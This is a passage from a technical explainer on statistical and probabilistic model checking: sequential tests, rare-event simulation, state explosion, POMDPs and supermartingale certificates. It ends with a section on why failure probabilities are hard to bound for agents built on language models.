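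The errors also occur on ordinary models. Budde and colleagues tested intervals for expected rewards, such as average costs, on 44 benchmark problems and repeated each analysis 5,000 times. The normal interval fell significantly short of its stated 95% on 10 of the problems and the Chow–Robbins interval on 16, while two sound methods never fell short. In the worst case, the Chow–Robbins interval contained the true value in only 72% of the analyses.

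### Tests that may stop early

Often we only need to know whether the failure probability is below a limit. Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* can answer this with far fewer runs by stopping early.

Suppose we want to tell a failure probability of 0.01 or less from one of 0.02 or more. The test keeps a score that starts at 1. Every successful run multiplies the score by 0.99/0.98, since success is slightly more likely if the failure probability is 0.01. Every failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.02, or one half. If the true failure probability is 0.02, the expected factor is

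$$0.98\cdot\frac{0.99}{0.98}+0.02\cdot\frac12=1,$$

and for higher failure probabilities it is below 1. In all these cases the score is a non-negative supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. When it does reach 20, we can stop and conclude that the failure probability is below 0.02. By the same argument, a score of 1/20 lets us conclude that it is above 0.01. Between 0.01 and 0.02, the *indifference region*, the test may give either answer.

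Without failures, the score reaches 20 after 296 runs, and each failure adds about 68 runs to that total. If the true failure probability is 0.005, the test takes about 450 runs on average. Okamoto's formula requires 73,778 runs to estimate the probability to within 0.005.

The same test works for very small limits. To show that a failure probability is below one in a million, we can test one in a million against one in ten million. This takes about 3.3 million runs if none fails, and each failure adds about 2.6 million. The analyst can continue after a failure, which the simple count of successful runs doesn't allow.

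### Runs without an end

Simulation cannot directly cover an infinite horizon, because a run that has not failed yet may still fail later. Daca and colleagues describe a run that has moved between the same two states for a while. Either the system can never leave these states, or one of them has a transition out that is so rare it has not occurred yet. In their example, such a transition would raise the probability of eventually reaching the target from 0.5 to 1.

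To rule this out, we need to know something about the model. Suppose every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}=0.01$. If one of the two states had a way out, the chance of missing it on 500 visits to that state would be at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. So after 500 visits to each state, the program can treat the group as closed with 99% confidence and end the run. A run may pass through several groups that look closed, so the program requires more visits for each new one.

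Previous methods that used $p_{\min}$ fixed the length of runs in advance. Here that length would be about 100 raised to the number of states. Analysing each run as it develops makes the problem practical when the system quickly enters a small closed group, which is common in benchmark models. But the program must store the states it has visited and allocate part of $\delta$ to deciding which groups are closed. Most tools avoid this by assuming that every run ends in a single recognisable final state.

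A lower limit on the transition probabilities is often easy to get. If the model is written in PRISM's language, a program can read the limit off the text without building any states. But if we know neither such a limit nor which transitions are possible, no amount of simulation can give a guarantee. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* explains this with a coin that has only landed on tails. The probability that it will eventually land on heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if not, and we cannot tell which from any finite number of tails.

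### Making rare failures more frequent

Rare failures are no harder than common ones for a model checker that solves equations, but when failures are rare, plain simulation spends nearly all its time on runs without one. There are two main ways to reduce this waste.

*Importance sampling* simulates a changed model in which failures are more frequent. To correct for the change, it gives each failing run a weight equal to the run's probability in the original model divided by its probability in the changed one. The estimated failure probability is the average weight over all runs, with runs that don't fail counting as 0.

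Suppose a system fails if three safeguards all break down, each independently with probability 0.01. The failure probability is one in a million. In the changed model, each safeguard breaks down with probability 0.5, so one run in eight fails. A failing run has the weight

$$\left(\frac{0.01}{0.5}\right)^3=8\cdot10^{-6},$$

and the average weight is $\frac18\cdot 8\cdot10^{-6}=10^{-6}$, as it should be. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is about 2.6% of the failure probability. Plain simulation would need 1.4 billion runs to be as precise.

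*Importance splitting* keeps the system's probabilities unchanged and copies the runs that get closer to failure. Suppose the system fails once three safeguards have broken down one after another. We simulate 10,000 runs, and the first safeguard breaks down in about 100 of them. We then start 10,000 new runs from the states those 100 reached, count how often the second safeguard breaks down, and do the same for the third. If each fraction is about 0.01, multiplying them gives an estimate of about $0.01^3$, with a relative standard error of about 17%. Without splitting, 30,000 runs would most likely include no failures.

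This version, called *Fixed Effort*, simulates a set number of runs from each level. Another version, RESTART, splits a run whenever it reaches a higher level and removes surplus copies that fall back. If a run splits into seven, each later failure counts as 1/7. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) illustrates this with repeated coin tosses.

Splitting needs an *importance function*, which estimates how close each state is to failure. A program can construct one by searching backwards from the unsafe set and counting the steps. The program also has to choose the levels at which to split runs into copies. If it chooses too few, hardly any runs reach the next level and the simulation dies out, but if it chooses too many, the simulation spends its time managing copies.

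Counting the steps left before failure can be misleading when timing matters. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) gives the example of a backup power supply and a mains connection that must fail in a certain order. Failure may look only a few steps away even though the timers already rule it out. The paper's method uses all the times at which each component could still fail, given how long it has been running, and ends runs that can no longer fail before the deadline. In the paper's experiments, this made the estimates substantially more accurate.

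### When the error estimate is wrong too

Suppose the system with three safeguards also fails if there is a power surge, which has a probability of two in a million. The true failure probability is then about three in a million. If the analyst overlooks surges when changing the model, they stay as rare as before, and there is a 98% chance that none occurs in 10,000 runs. In that case the estimate is still one in a million, with a standard error of 2.6%. This is about a third of the true value, but the analyst can't tell from the data, because the standard error is calculated from the same runs. If one run does include a surge, it has a weight of about 1 and raises the estimate to about 100 in a million.

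Splitting has the same weakness. A surge skips all the levels, so the first 10,000 runs will probably miss it.

The main limitation of importance sampling is that its error is hard to bound formally, according to *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015). In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), some importance-sampling intervals with a target of about 95% contained the true value only 86% of the time. *Conservative Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Intervals using Importance Sampling* (2010) also found intervals that missed too often, and showed that a conservative correction restores the stated confidence without making them excessively long. For systems as complicated as self-driving cars, it may be impossible to design a changed model with proven efficiency,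 according to *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023).

Importance sampling can give a sound interval if we know the largest possible weight. Without surges, every failing run in the example has the same weight. If 1,250 out of 10,000 runs fail, we can compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the fraction of failing runs and multiply it by $8\cdot10^{-6}$. The resulting interval, from 0.95 to 1.05 in a million, is guaranteed to have at least 95% confidence. With surges, a weight can be as large as 1, and a sound method has to allow for that even if no surge occurs in the simulated runs.

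One can also prove that some inputs are harmless and sample only the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) does this for deterministic programs with random inputs. In its example, a safety monitor receives numbers from a known distribution, and a fault can occur only if the number is at least 50, which has a probability of 0.0057. A solver proves that all smaller inputs are safe, so only inputs of 50 or more are sampled. If 3,000 of these samples cause no failure, the failure probability for such inputs is below 0.001 with 95% confidence, so the overall probability is below 5.7 in a million. Plain simulation would need about 525,000 runs to show this. In the paper's experiments, the combined method needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain simulation. Unlike the error estimate that missed the surges, this bound accounts for every input, because those left out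 of the sampling are proved safe.

### Simulation needs a policy

A simulator needs a policy to produce runs of an MDP, so many tools pick each action at random with equal probability. In the job example, the probability of failure is 0.031 under this policy but 0.052 under the worst one, and no number of runs under the random policy will reveal the higher figure.

The difference can be far larger. Suppose a system fails only if someone picks the wrong one of two options 20 times in a row. Its worst-case failure probability is 1, but if the choices are random, it fails in only about one in a million runs.

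*Lightweight strategy sampling* tries many policies, storing each one only as a number, typically of 32 bits. Whenever a run reaches a state with several actions, the simulator applies a hash function (which scrambles its input in a fixed way) to the number and the state together, and uses the result to pick an action. The same number always leads to the same action in the same state, so it defines a complete policy. The simulator can then estimate the failure probability of each sampled policy and report the highest estimate.

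A statistical model checker that estimates the failure probability under many policies has to divide the allowed error probability $\delta$ among them. If it computed a 95% interval for each of 1,000 policies, up to 50 intervals could be expected to miss the true probability, and the policy with the highest estimate is especially likely to be one whose estimate is too high. Giving each policy a thousandth of $\delta$ keeps the probability that any interval misses to at most $\delta$. For a precision of 0.01, Okamoto's formula then requires 52,984 runs per policy instead of 18,445.

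The result is a sound lower bound on the worst-case failure probability, because the worst policy is at least as bad as any sampled one, but it gives no upper bound. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) calls this a fundamental limitation, since the sampling may always have missed a better or worse policy. In the example with 20 choices, only about one policy in a million causes failure. We could conclude more if we knew the probability of sampling the worst policy, but finding that probability is essentially as hard as solving the original problem.

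This makes the method good at finding dangerous policies in very large models and unsuitable for certifying that there are none.

### Estimating every transition

To get an upper bound on the worst case, a program can estimate the probabilities of individual transitions instead of whole runs. It tries every action in every state many times, computes a confidence interval for each transition probability, and solves the resulting interval MDP by robust value iteration. If every interval contains the true probability, the bound holds for every policy, including those nobody has simulated.

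The confidence that all the intervals are right depends on how the program divides $\delta$ among them. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one interval misses its true value is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. The job example has ten transitions, so each interval can have a 0.005 probability of missing if the overall confidence is to be 95%.

Suppose we try each of the four actions 10,000 times and the observed frequencies match the true probabilities exactly. Okamoto's formula gives each interval a half-width of 0.017, which puts an upper bound of 0.071 on the worst-case failure probability. Clopper–Pearson intervals lower the bound to about 0.059, while the true worst-case probability is 0.052.

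Meggendorfer and colleagues reduce the number of samples further by using what they know about the model:

- If an action has only two possible next states, one interval is enough, because the other probability is 1 minus the first. In the job example this leaves eight intervals instead of ten.
- If a graph search has already shown that a state has the value 0 or 1, the program doesn't need the probabilities of its transitions.
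- Inside an end component, the exact probabilities don't affect the result, so the program only has to estimate the transitions that lead out.
- If there is only one way into a state, the program can estimate the probability of passing through it in a single step.

Together with better intervals, these savings reduced the number of samples by a factor of more than ten on six of nine benchmark problems. For one question about a network protocol, 455 samples gave the same precision as 61,140 had before. Other problems stayed difficult. On a wireless network model, the older method collected almost 2.5 million samples and still left an interval with a width of 0.91, which barely narrows the range of possible probabilities. The improved method needed 179,046 samples to reach the same precision.

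The program also has to store the whole graph of the model, so it loses plain simulation's advantage of using little memory. It also needs a list of the possible transitions. If there is no such list, it can again use a lower limit $p_{\min}$ on the transition probabilities. Once the lower limits on the probabilities of the next states observed from a given state add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, there can't be another next state, because its probability would be below $p_{\min}$.

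### Intervals that hold at every moment

In practice, nobody knows in advance how many samples an MDP needs, so most programs collect some, compute a bound, and collect more if the bound is too loose. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* shows that most published versions of this method have a flawed proof because they use the full $\delta$ in every round.

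A 95% interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true value at any one moment, but the chance that it misses at some moment is higher, and a program that checks the interval often enough may stop at such a moment. The usual intervals have a half-width proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. By the law of the iterated logarithm, random fluctuations exceed any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt n$ again and again, because the largest ones shrink only in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln\ln n}/\sqrt n$, and $\sqrt{\ln\ln n}$ grows without limit. If sampling continues forever, the interval will therefore miss the true value at some point with probability 1. The paper reports no practical case in which the existing programs failed reliably, probably because they use Okamoto's wide intervals, but there is no guarantee that such a case won't occur.

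A simple fix is to give the first round half of $\delta$, the second a quarter, and so on. The total never exceeds $\delta$, but later rounds get very little and need wide intervals. A better solution is a *confidence sequence*, which provides an interval after every sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all of these intervals contain the true value, so the program can stop at any time, for any reason.

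One way to build a confidence sequence extends Wald's test. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th sample takes a certain transition and 0 otherwise. Before each sample, the program predicts the probability of this transition from the earlier samples. Call this prediction $u_i$. For each possible value $q$ of the true probability, it keeps the score

$$M_n(q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u_i^{\,x_i}(1-u_i)^{1-x_i}}{q^{\,x_i}(1-q)^{1-x_i}}.$$

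If $q$ is the true probability, the expected factor at each step is 1, whatever the prediction. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. The program discards every $q$ whose score reaches this level, and the remaining values form the interval.

Being able to stop at any time requires more samples. Suppose the program predicts $u_i=(k+1)/(i+1)$, where $k$ is the number of times the transition has occurred so far. If the transition never occurs, the program needs about 20 million samples to conclude with 95% confidence that the transition's probability is below one in a million. An analyst who fixes the number of samples beforehand needs three million. The sequential test with a well-chosen alternative needed 3.3 million, so most of the extra samples are needed because the program doesn't start with a guess of how rare the transition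 is.

In an MDP, the new method divides $\delta$ among all state-action pairs and runs a confidence sequence for each pair. It can update its bounds after every sample and direct the simulation to the parts of the model where more data would help. The best variant directly bounds the average value of the next state, which is the only quantity the Bellman operator uses, instead of estimating transition probabilities. On average, the new implementation needed a fiftieth as many samples as a corrected version of the earlier sound method.

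All of this assumes that the program can always determine the system's exact state and has a complete list of the actions available there. A single action missing from the list could raise the worst-case failure probability from 0 to 1, and samples of the other actions would not reveal it.

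## How large and how rich an environment can be model checked?

Each yes-or-no variable added to a model can double the number of states, a growth that computer scientists call *state explosion*. A model with 40 such variables can have 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 × 10¹². Storing one failure probability per state, at eight bytes each, takes nearly nine terabytes, and the transitions need space too.

A large state space strains probabilistic model checking in two ways, as Hahn and Hartmanns (2020) explain in *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking*. The standard algorithms keep the whole model in memory, and they also store and repeatedly update several numbers for every state. Every remedy relies on some regularity in the model, so a method that can handle 10⁷⁸ states in one system may fail on a much smaller one.

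### Storing many states in a small diagram

A *binary decision diagram* stores a set of states as a graph. Each node stands for one yes-or-no variable and has two outgoing edges, one for each value. To look up a state, a program starts at the top and follows the edges that match the state's values until it reaches a leaf, which shows whether the state belongs to the set.

The diagram saves memory because it stores identical parts only once. For example, about 550 billion states have an even number of the 40 variables set to "yes". The diagram can represent this set by recording, at each variable, only whether the number of "yes" values so far is even or odd. That takes one node for the first variable and two for each of the other 39, so the diagram has 79 nodes and two leaves.

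The order of the variables can greatly affect the size of the diagram. Suppose the 40 variables describe 20 components and their 20 backups, and the set contains the states in which every backup matches its component. If each backup comes directly after its component, the diagram has 60 nodes. If all the components come first, the diagram must distinguish 2²⁰ combinations before it reaches the first backup, so it has more than three million nodes.

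A diagram that stores probabilities needs a separate leaf for each different number. Transition probabilities often repeat, but the values that value iteration computes rarely do. Hahn and Hartmanns show this with a seven-state model of Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a device choose its own network address. After five rounds of value iteration, all seven states have different values, so a diagram saves no memory. By default, PRISM therefore stores the model in a diagram and the values in an ordinary list, which again needs eight bytes per state.

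Regular models can still be very large. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an early study of the Bluetooth protocol in which analysts built several Markov chains with more than 10¹⁰ states each. The analysts used them to find out how much the results depended on the protocol version and the model's assumptions.

Hahn and Hartmanns use diagrams only for the data that compress well. Their program first collects all reachable states in a diagram, along with the number of predecessors of each state. It then goes through the states again, storing their transitions explicitly, and deletes each state once it has processed all of that state's predecessors.

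Deleting a state must not change the failure probability. In the job example, under the policy of working carefully and repairing, "working" leads to "degraded" with probability 0.05, and from there the job returns to "working" with probability 0.9 or fails with probability 0.1. To delete "degraded", the program sends 0.045 of the 0.05 back to "working" and 0.005 to "failed". "Working" now returns to itself with probability 0.25 + 0.045 = 0.295. To remove this loop, the program divides 0.005 by 1 − 0.295 = 0.705. The failure probability is therefore 1/141, the exact value that value iteration approached but never reached. In Hahn and Hartmanns' experiments, this method solved very large models with very little memory.

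### A satellite with 10⁷⁸ states

In *Model checking of spacecraft operational designs*, Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues (2025) measured how well current tools scale on one kind of engineering model. They described the operating modes of a satellite as a set of *state machines*, a few for central systems and one for each piece of equipment, such as a battery or a thruster. Constraints link the machines; for example, the payload may be on only while the satellite is pointing precisely.

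The design was enlarged from 9 machines to 254 by copying equipment. Each tool then had 30 minutes and 10 GB of memory to check it for *deadlocks*, states in which no machine can make another move.

| Messages between machines | How the tool stores states | Largest design checked |
|---|---|---|
| none | one by one | 19 to 27 machines, depending on the tool |
| none | decision diagrams | 254 machines, with every tool |
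| sender and receiver act together | decision diagrams | 254 machines, with Storm only |
| messages wait in a queue with one place | decision diagrams (Storm) | 37 machines |
| messages wait in a queue with three places | decision diagrams (Storm) | 26 machines |

The largest design without messages has 5.9 × 10⁷⁸ states, and the model checker NuSMV checked it in 50 seconds. When sender and receiver act together, the number of states is similar, but two of the three tools ran out of time on larger designs because the diagrams grew. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how hard a model is to check, and communication between the parts matters more.

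These results don't carry over to failure probabilities. The tools only had to check whether a deadlock exists, so they never had to compute a number for each state. No computer could store 10⁷⁸ numbers, and a diagram would help only if the numbers took very few distinct values.

### Merging states and splitting systems

A model checker can treat two states as one if they have the same future as far as the unsafe set is concerned. In a Markov chain, it may merge a group of states if they are all safe or all unsafe and all have the same probability of moving into each of the other groups. In an MDP, the states must also have matching actions. Such states are called *bisimilar*.

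Ten copies of the job example have about a million states. If the copies are identical and we only care how many have failed, we can just track how many jobs are in each of the four states, which reduces the model to 286 states. Similarly, 40 identical yes-or-no components need 41 states instead of 1.1 trillion. If we care about one particular component, we can track it separately and count the rest, which takes 80 states.

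Merging stops working when the components differ. If each of the ten jobs has a slightly different failure probability, almost no two states behave exactly the same from then on, and the model returns to about a million states. Some merging algorithms also have to build the full model first, so they save calculation time but not the memory needed to build it.

*Compositional* methods analyse the parts of a system separately and combine the results. Each job fails with probability at most 0.052, so by the union bound, the probability that at least one of ten jobs fails is at most 0.52. The exact worst case for ten independent jobs is 1 − 0.948¹⁰, or about 0.41. The union bound is looser, but it needs a model with four states instead of a million.

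If the parts affect one another, each analysis needs an assumption about the rest of the system. Suppose a drone crashes with probability at most 0.02 as long as its battery stays above a certain level, whatever else the battery does. A separate model shows that the battery falls below that level with probability at most 0.01, however the drone flies. Together, these results show that the drone crashes with probability at most 0.03. The method works well when a short assumption is enough. If the drone's safety depends on the exact charge at every moment, the assumption has to repeat most of the battery model, and splitting the system saves little work.

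### Exploring only the states that matter

Often, most of a model's states are very unlikely to occur in a run. *Learning algorithms for verification of Markov decision processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents algorithms that build only part of the model while computing lower and upper bounds on the probability of failure. An unexplored state could have any probability of leading to failure, so its bounds are 0 and 1.

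Suppose that "degraded" in the job example is the entrance to a repair system with a million states of its own. The program starts in "working" and computes bounds for both actions. It then repeatedly updates the action with the highest upper bound, because that action could still turn out to be the worst:

| Step | Upper bound for working fast | Upper bound for working carefully | Bounds for "working" |
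|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| try both actions | 0.02 + 0.08 · 1 = 0.10 | 0.25 · 1 + 0.05 · 1 = 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.30 |
| update "careful" | 0.10 | 0.25 · 0.30 + 0.05 · 1 = 0.125 | 0.02 to 0.125 |
| update "careful" | 0.10 | 0.25 · 0.125 + 0.05 · 1 = 0.081 | 0.02 to 0.10 |

The failure probability is therefore at most 0.10 whatever happens in the repair system, and the program has not explored any of that system's states. If the permitted level is 0.10, the analysis is finished. If it is lower, the program has to explore further, but a rough answer may be enough. Once the value of "degraded" is known to within 0.1, the remaining gap for working fast is 0.08 · 0.1 = 0.008.

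The program simulates runs that follow the actions with the highest upper bounds, and updates the bounds of the states they visit. If an action is as bad as its upper bound, its lower bound rises to meet it; otherwise the upper bound falls. Brázdil and colleagues prove that both bounds are correct after every update. They also prove that the gap shrinks below any chosen precision with probability 1, as long as the program keeps trying all the actions that still have the highest upper bound, and all their possible next states. As in interval iteration, the program has to merge the states of end components, but it must find them while still building the model.

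The policy that guides this search can be useless for showing how the system fails, even when the bounds are correct. Suppose one action causes failure with probability 1/2. Another never causes failure, but it ends the run with a tiny probability and otherwise returns to the same state. The upper bound for the harmless action starts at 1 and falls slowly. The program stops when this bound gets close enough to 1/2, but it may still be the higher of the two upper bounds, so the policy would choose the harmless action. An analyst who wants to see how the system can fail should therefore choose actions by their lower bounds.

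Brázdil and colleagues also adapt the method to systems with unknown transition probabilities, where the bounds hold only with a stated confidence. Here they correct their 2014 conference paper, which applied a statistical inequality for independent events to dependent ones. They found a similar mistake in the learning algorithm that paper was based on.

Their article contains proofs but no new experiments, and for practical results it cites PET, a tool that uses the method. PET was orders of magnitude faster than other tools on several families of models, but on others it had to explore nearly the whole state space and gained no advantage. Hahn and Hartmanns write that models in which a small part of the state space has most of the probability are "not abundant" among existing case studies. Very low limits are also difficult to prove. To show that the probability of failure is below one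 in a million, the program must explore until the probability of reaching unexplored states is below one in a million under every policy, unless it has some other bound for those states.

### When nobody can see the state

More memory helps with all the difficulties described so far, but not with hidden information. A policy can use the exact state in an ordinary MDP, but in a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP) it can use only observations, such as the readings of an unreliable sensor.

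Suppose a valve is stuck open or stuck shut, with equal probability. An operator has to press one of two buttons, and the wrong one causes a failure. A sensor shows the valve's true position with probability 0.8, independently at each reading. The failure probability is 0.2 if the operator trusts a single reading, 0.104 if they follow the majority of three readings, and 0.058 if they follow the majority of five. The best choice depends on all the readings so far.

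The operator can summarise the history as a *belief*, which gives the probability of each hidden state. Each reading changes the odds that the valve is open by a factor of 4, up or down. Replacing states with beliefs turns a POMDP into an ordinary MDP, but usually one with infinitely many states, since there is no limit to how far the odds can move.

In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that this problem has no general solution. There is no algorithm that takes any finite POMDP, any unsafe set $U$ and any limit $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and always correctly decides whether

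$$\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\text{reach } U)>\lambda\quad\text{for some policy }\sigma\text{ that sees only the observations.}$$

Over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can reliably distinguish POMDPs in which some policy almost certainly fails from those in which every policy almost certainly stays safe, so even approximating the maximum failure probability is impossible in general.

Analysts can still get a useful upper bound on the worst-case failure probability by assuming that policies see everything and solving the ordinary MDP. Extra information can't reduce the harm that the worst policy does, so the bound is sound, but it may be too high. For example, a malicious operator who gets one sensor reading can make the valve system fail with probability 0.8, but one who sees the valve can make it fail every time.

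The same calculation gives a lower limit on the failure probability that any controller can achieve. In the valve system this limit is 0, because a controller that could see the full state would never fail. Any particular controller with finite memory gives an upper limit on the lowest achievable failure probability. Combining the controller with the POMDP produces a Markov chain that an ordinary model checker can solve. For example, the controller that follows the majority of three readings has a failure probability of 0.104. The tool PAYNT searches for controllers of this kind.

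Over a finite horizon, the question is decidable because only finitely many deterministic policies need checking. But with two actions, two possible observations and ten decisions, there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸, so practical algorithms must avoid checking them one by one. Longer horizons give increasing lower bounds on the worst case, which converge to the true value. A search over longer and longer horizons will therefore eventually find a policy that exceeds the limit if one exists, but may otherwise run forever.

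An algorithm can also decide whether a controller can avoid failure with certainty. The answer depends only on which states the system could be in, not on their exact probabilities, and a finite POMDP has finitely many sets of states.

Software for models with hidden states (POMDPs) is less developed than software for ordinary MDPs. The tool competitions of 2019 and 2020 used 100 basic problems on Markov chains, MDPs and similar models. The 2023 edition covered 19 tools and ten harder types of problem. It used 229 benchmark problems to test state-space generation, 16 for games between players with opposite aims, and only three for POMDPs. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, the report on that edition, describes tool support for games and POMDPs as "in its infancy".

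### Infinitely many states or models at once

Some models have infinitely many states. In a chemical reaction, for instance, the number of molecules of a substance may have no fixed limit. Tools such as STAMINA and INFAMY build part of the infinite model and extend it step by step. As with partial exploration, the upper bound must include the probability that the system leaves the part built so far.

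A supermartingale can cover all the states with one formula. Suppose a machine works through a backlog. In each step, the backlog grows by one item with probability 0.4 and shrinks by one with probability 0.6. The run ends when the backlog is empty, and the machine fails if it reaches $N$ items. For a backlog of $n$ items, take

$$B(n)=\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{N-n}.$$

$B(n)$ is 1 at $n=N$. Adding an item multiplies $B$ by 3/2 and removing one multiplies it by 2/3, so the expected factor per step is 0.4 · 3/2 + 0.6 · 2/3 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the failure probability is therefore at most $B(n)$. Starting from 10 items with $N=40$, it is at most about five in a million. The formula holds for every $N$, so one proof gives a bound for models of every size. Replacing 2/3 with $q/(1-q)$ extends the bound to any growth probability $q$ below 1/2.

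Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, turn the second idea into a general method. A *parametric MDP* has transition probabilities that depend on one or more unknown numbers, such as $q$. Mallik and Žikelić add these parameters to the state as components that never change, which they call *parameter flattening*. A certificate is then a function $V(s,u)$ of the state $s$ and the parameters $u$ that satisfies the usual supermartingale conditions for every permitted $u$.

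The parameters of a parametric MDP stay fixed during a run, so it can keep the probability of a gust equal on both legs of the earlier mission, which an interval MDP cannot do.

Mallik and Žikelić prove that such certificates give a sound upper bound on the probability of ever leaving a safe set and a sound lower bound on the probability of reaching a target. Either bound can apply to all policies or to one that the method finds. The states and actions may be finite or infinite, discrete or continuous.

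Finding a certificate automatically requires stronger assumptions. As in sum-of-squares programming, the system must be polynomial and the noise must have known moments. The tool fixes a polynomial template for $V$, but it finds the coefficients with an SMT solver. If it cannot prove anything for the whole range of parameters, it halves the range and tries each half.

The experiments use a random walk with only one state variable. In each step, the position changes by $a+u_1+u_2w$. The policy picks $a$ between 0 and 0.6, and $w$ is random, between −0.75 and 0.25. The parameters $u_1$ and $u_2$ lie between −1 and 1. The walk starts between 2 and 3, and the program must find the parameters for which some policy makes the walk reach 90 with probability at least 0.9.

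With both parameters unknown, the program settled 87.5% of the parameter range in about three minutes using the solver MathSAT5. With Z3, it took longer than that to settle 60% and could not settle 70% within 15 minutes. When only $u_1$ was unknown, Z3 was faster.

Some of these cases are easy. One of the printed certificates covers $u_1$ between 0.25 and 0.5 with $u_2=1$, under the policy that always picks 0.6. The walk then rises by at least 0.6 + 0.25 − 0.75 = 0.1 with each step, so it is certain to reach 90.

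Another printed certificate fails a check by hand. It is meant to prove that the walk stays at or below 90 with probability at least 0.1 under every policy, for $u_1$ between −0.25 and −0.125. But if the policy picks 0.6 and $u_1=-0.125$, the walk rises by 0.225 per step on average and the certificate's value rises with it, which violates the conditions. The mistake may be only in the printed example, but the percentages would be more convincing if the certificates behind them were independently checked.

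This method applies to families of systems that differ in their parameters but have the same number of state variables. It cannot cover swarms of every size, because each extra drone adds variables. One proof for all sizes has to rely on something simpler that they share, like the single count in the backlog example.

### Choosing what to leave out

Most models are small because their makers chose to leave details out. To plan a robot's movements in an office building, one team reduced the building to a map of places and the connections between them; Kwiatkowska and colleagues reproduce the map. Such a model has no state for the robot's exact position in a corridor, and it represents people who might be in the way only through the probabilities that the robot's moves succeed.

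The satellite model by Chrszon and colleagues doesn't specify how long anything takes or how late a message arrives, so the tools check every possible order of events. If real delays only rule out some of these orders, they cannot add a deadlock that the tools missed, though some reported deadlocks may be impossible in practice.

Chrszon and colleagues discovered several deadlocks while building the smallest version of their model, which had 9 machines and 3,273 states. Some came from modelling mistakes, and others from design errors in which too many constraints blocked one another. The deadlocks would have been difficult to find by simulation because they required a very specific order of events.

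The Zeroconf model of Hahn and Hartmanns leaves out far more. A new device joins a network in which 32 of 256 addresses are taken. There are more than 10⁷⁶ ways to distribute those addresses among the 32 devices, but the model records only whether the newcomer's choice is taken, which has a probability of 1/8. This loses nothing if the newcomer picks at random. The device then checks the address four times. If the address is taken, each check misses this with probability 0.2 because a message gets lost. The device keeps the address if all four checks miss the conflict and otherwise picks a new one. The probability $x$ that it ends up with an address already in use satisfies

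$$x=\tfrac18\cdot 0.2^4+\tfrac18\,(1-0.2^4)\,x,$$

which gives about 0.00023.

This figure depends on messages being lost independently. If interference lasts so long that it blocks either all four checks or none, $0.2^4$ becomes 0.2 and the probability rises to 0.028, about 120 times as high. A modeller who knows nothing about the pattern of losses can use an MDP, in which a policy chooses whether each message is lost. The worst policy loses every message, which gives a bound of 1/8.

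## What can be bounded when an agent's actions cannot be listed in advance?

The worst-case failure probability is a maximum over actions, so a model checker needs a list of the actions available in each state. No usable list exists for an agent built on a language model. Such an agent acts by writing text, including commands and programs that a computer then runs. It writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible outputs of 20 tokens, and even a short program takes hundreds of tokens.

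The usual remedies for state explosion don't help here, because nobody has a model of what most of these outputs would do. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that designers cannot enumerate an agent's possible failures in advance. They add that methods which restrict an agent's choices with an MDP require the MDP's transition probabilities, which are unavailable in these agents' environments.

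The maximum probability of failure over all possible actions would also tell us little. Some commands delete every file on the computer, so if the agent may run any command, that maximum is usually 1. To get a useful bound, we have to ask a narrower question, and each way of narrowing it has a drawback.

### Fixing the policy

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. If we treat the text so far as the state, text generation is a Markov chain with no nondeterministic choices. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks such chains with Storm. The user supplies an opening text, the number of tokens to generate, and a function that scores texts, for example for gender bias or similarity to a protected work. The unsafe set contains the texts with certain scores.

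The full chain is far too large, so the program keeps only the most likely tokens at each step. It adds tokens in decreasing order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$ or it has $k$ of them. The remaining probability goes to a final state, where generation stops.

In one experiment, Mistral-7B, a fairly small open model, continued the text "The player won because" for five tokens, with $\alpha=0.8$ and $k=15$. The chain had about 255,000 states. Generating its description took 6.4 hours, and building and checking the chain took another seven. The probability that the continuation leaned towards male terms was 0.0365.

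For the full language model, this number is only a lower bound, because the discarded texts may also count towards it. If each step keeps just 0.8 of the probability, five steps keep $0.8^5$, or about 0.33, and the other 0.67 ends up in the final state. To get an upper bound, we have to count that state as unsafe, as partial exploration does with unexplored states, so the bound could be as high as 0.71. For texts of ten tokens, Gross and colleagues used $\alpha=0.6$, which may keep as little as 0.6% of the probability.

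In one comparison, lowering the limit on tokens the program could keep per step from 32,000 to nine reduced the number of states from 9,637 to 499. For two tokens from the model Gemma-2B, the probability of a male-leaning text changed from 0.005 to 0.004.

This method cannot give a tight bound for longer texts. To discard at most 0.01 of the probability over 20 tokens, it has to keep about 0.9995 of the probability at each step. In the Gemma models, the three most likely tokens have a combined probability of only about 0.9 on average, and keeping even three tokens per step would produce 3.5 billion texts.

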